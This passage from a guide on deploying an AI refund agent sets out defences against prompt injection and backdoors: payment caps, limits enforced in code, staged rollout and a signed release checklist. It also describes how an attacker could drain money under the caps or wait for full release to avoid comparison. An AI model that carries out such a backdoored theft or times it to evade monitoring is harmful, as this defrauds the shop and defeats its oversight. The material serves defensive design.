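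Restricting tools helps least when the harmful action uses a tool that the agent needs, as the refund agent needs the tool that pays refunds. *ROPE* (2026), which enforces a policy on the agent's actions, kept attack success at 0.6% when users left the agent only some detail of an action to fill in. Every defence in the comparison had difficulty when users left the agent to choose the action itself, as the refund agent does when it decides whether to pay a refund.

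The shop can still limit the damage from wrong decisions. Suppose honest refunds average $1,200 a day, and the payment tool stops automatic payments at $2,000 a day and sends the remaining requests to employees. An attacker using a backdoor could then steal about $800 on an average day before automatic payments stop. If the shop checked payments against the previous month's once a week, it could lose about $5,600 before the first check. A separate limit for each customer, with linked accounts counted as one, would make it hard to steal even that much.

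These limits belong in ordinary code, as does the payment tool's check of the order record, because a planted rule could override an instruction in the prompt.

The shop can also release the agent gradually. For the first week, the new agent could handle 25 of the 500 daily requests while the old one handles the rest. If the new agent generally overpays, only 5% of requests are affected while employees compare the two. A thief can wait until the new agent handles every request, so the shop should keep the daily limit after the full release.

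### The release checklist

Shao and colleagues recommend that teams test every change a self-improving agent makes to itself before the change goes live, and keep a proven way to return to an earlier version. The checklist below applies the same idea to the refund build. Everyone who approves the release signs the hash of the pipeline they reviewed, and any later edit cancels all signatures. The engineer who ran the search can supply evidence but cannot sign.

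| Evidence required | Who signs | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Complete build record, with the winner recalculated from the saved scores | An engineer who did not run the search | A missing input, an unexplained abandoned run or a hash that doesn't match |
| A reason and source for every added instruction, example and tool | The manager responsible for the refund policy | An addition that nobody can explain, or a refund rule with no basis in the policy |
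| Results on final tickets that the search never used | An engineer who did not run the search | Reused tickets, or a score more than two standard errors below that of the agent now in service |
| Results on 300 forbidden and 300 valid requests, beside those of the starting pipeline | The manager responsible for the refund policy | Significantly more forbidden payments or wrongful refusals than the baseline |
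| Fixed and adaptive injection tests, with a list of the triggers tried | A security reviewer | A hidden instruction that causes a payment, or an attack program that also fails against a weak agent |
| Proof that the tests used the same models, serving software and settings as the live service | The engineer who runs the live service | Any difference that could change the agent's answers |
| A trial of the payment limits and of the return to the previous agent | The engineer who runs the live service | A limit that the agent can change, or a failed return |

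The two-standard-error rules will sometimes block a good agent by chance. The shop can then repeat the test once on a larger set of new requests, if it fixes the sample size in advance and keeps both results. If a manager wants to release the agent despite a failed check, the shop should record the manager's name, the reason and an expiry date for the exception. Until the shop resolves the problem, the agent can draft decisions for employees to approve, but it shouldn't have access to the payment tool.
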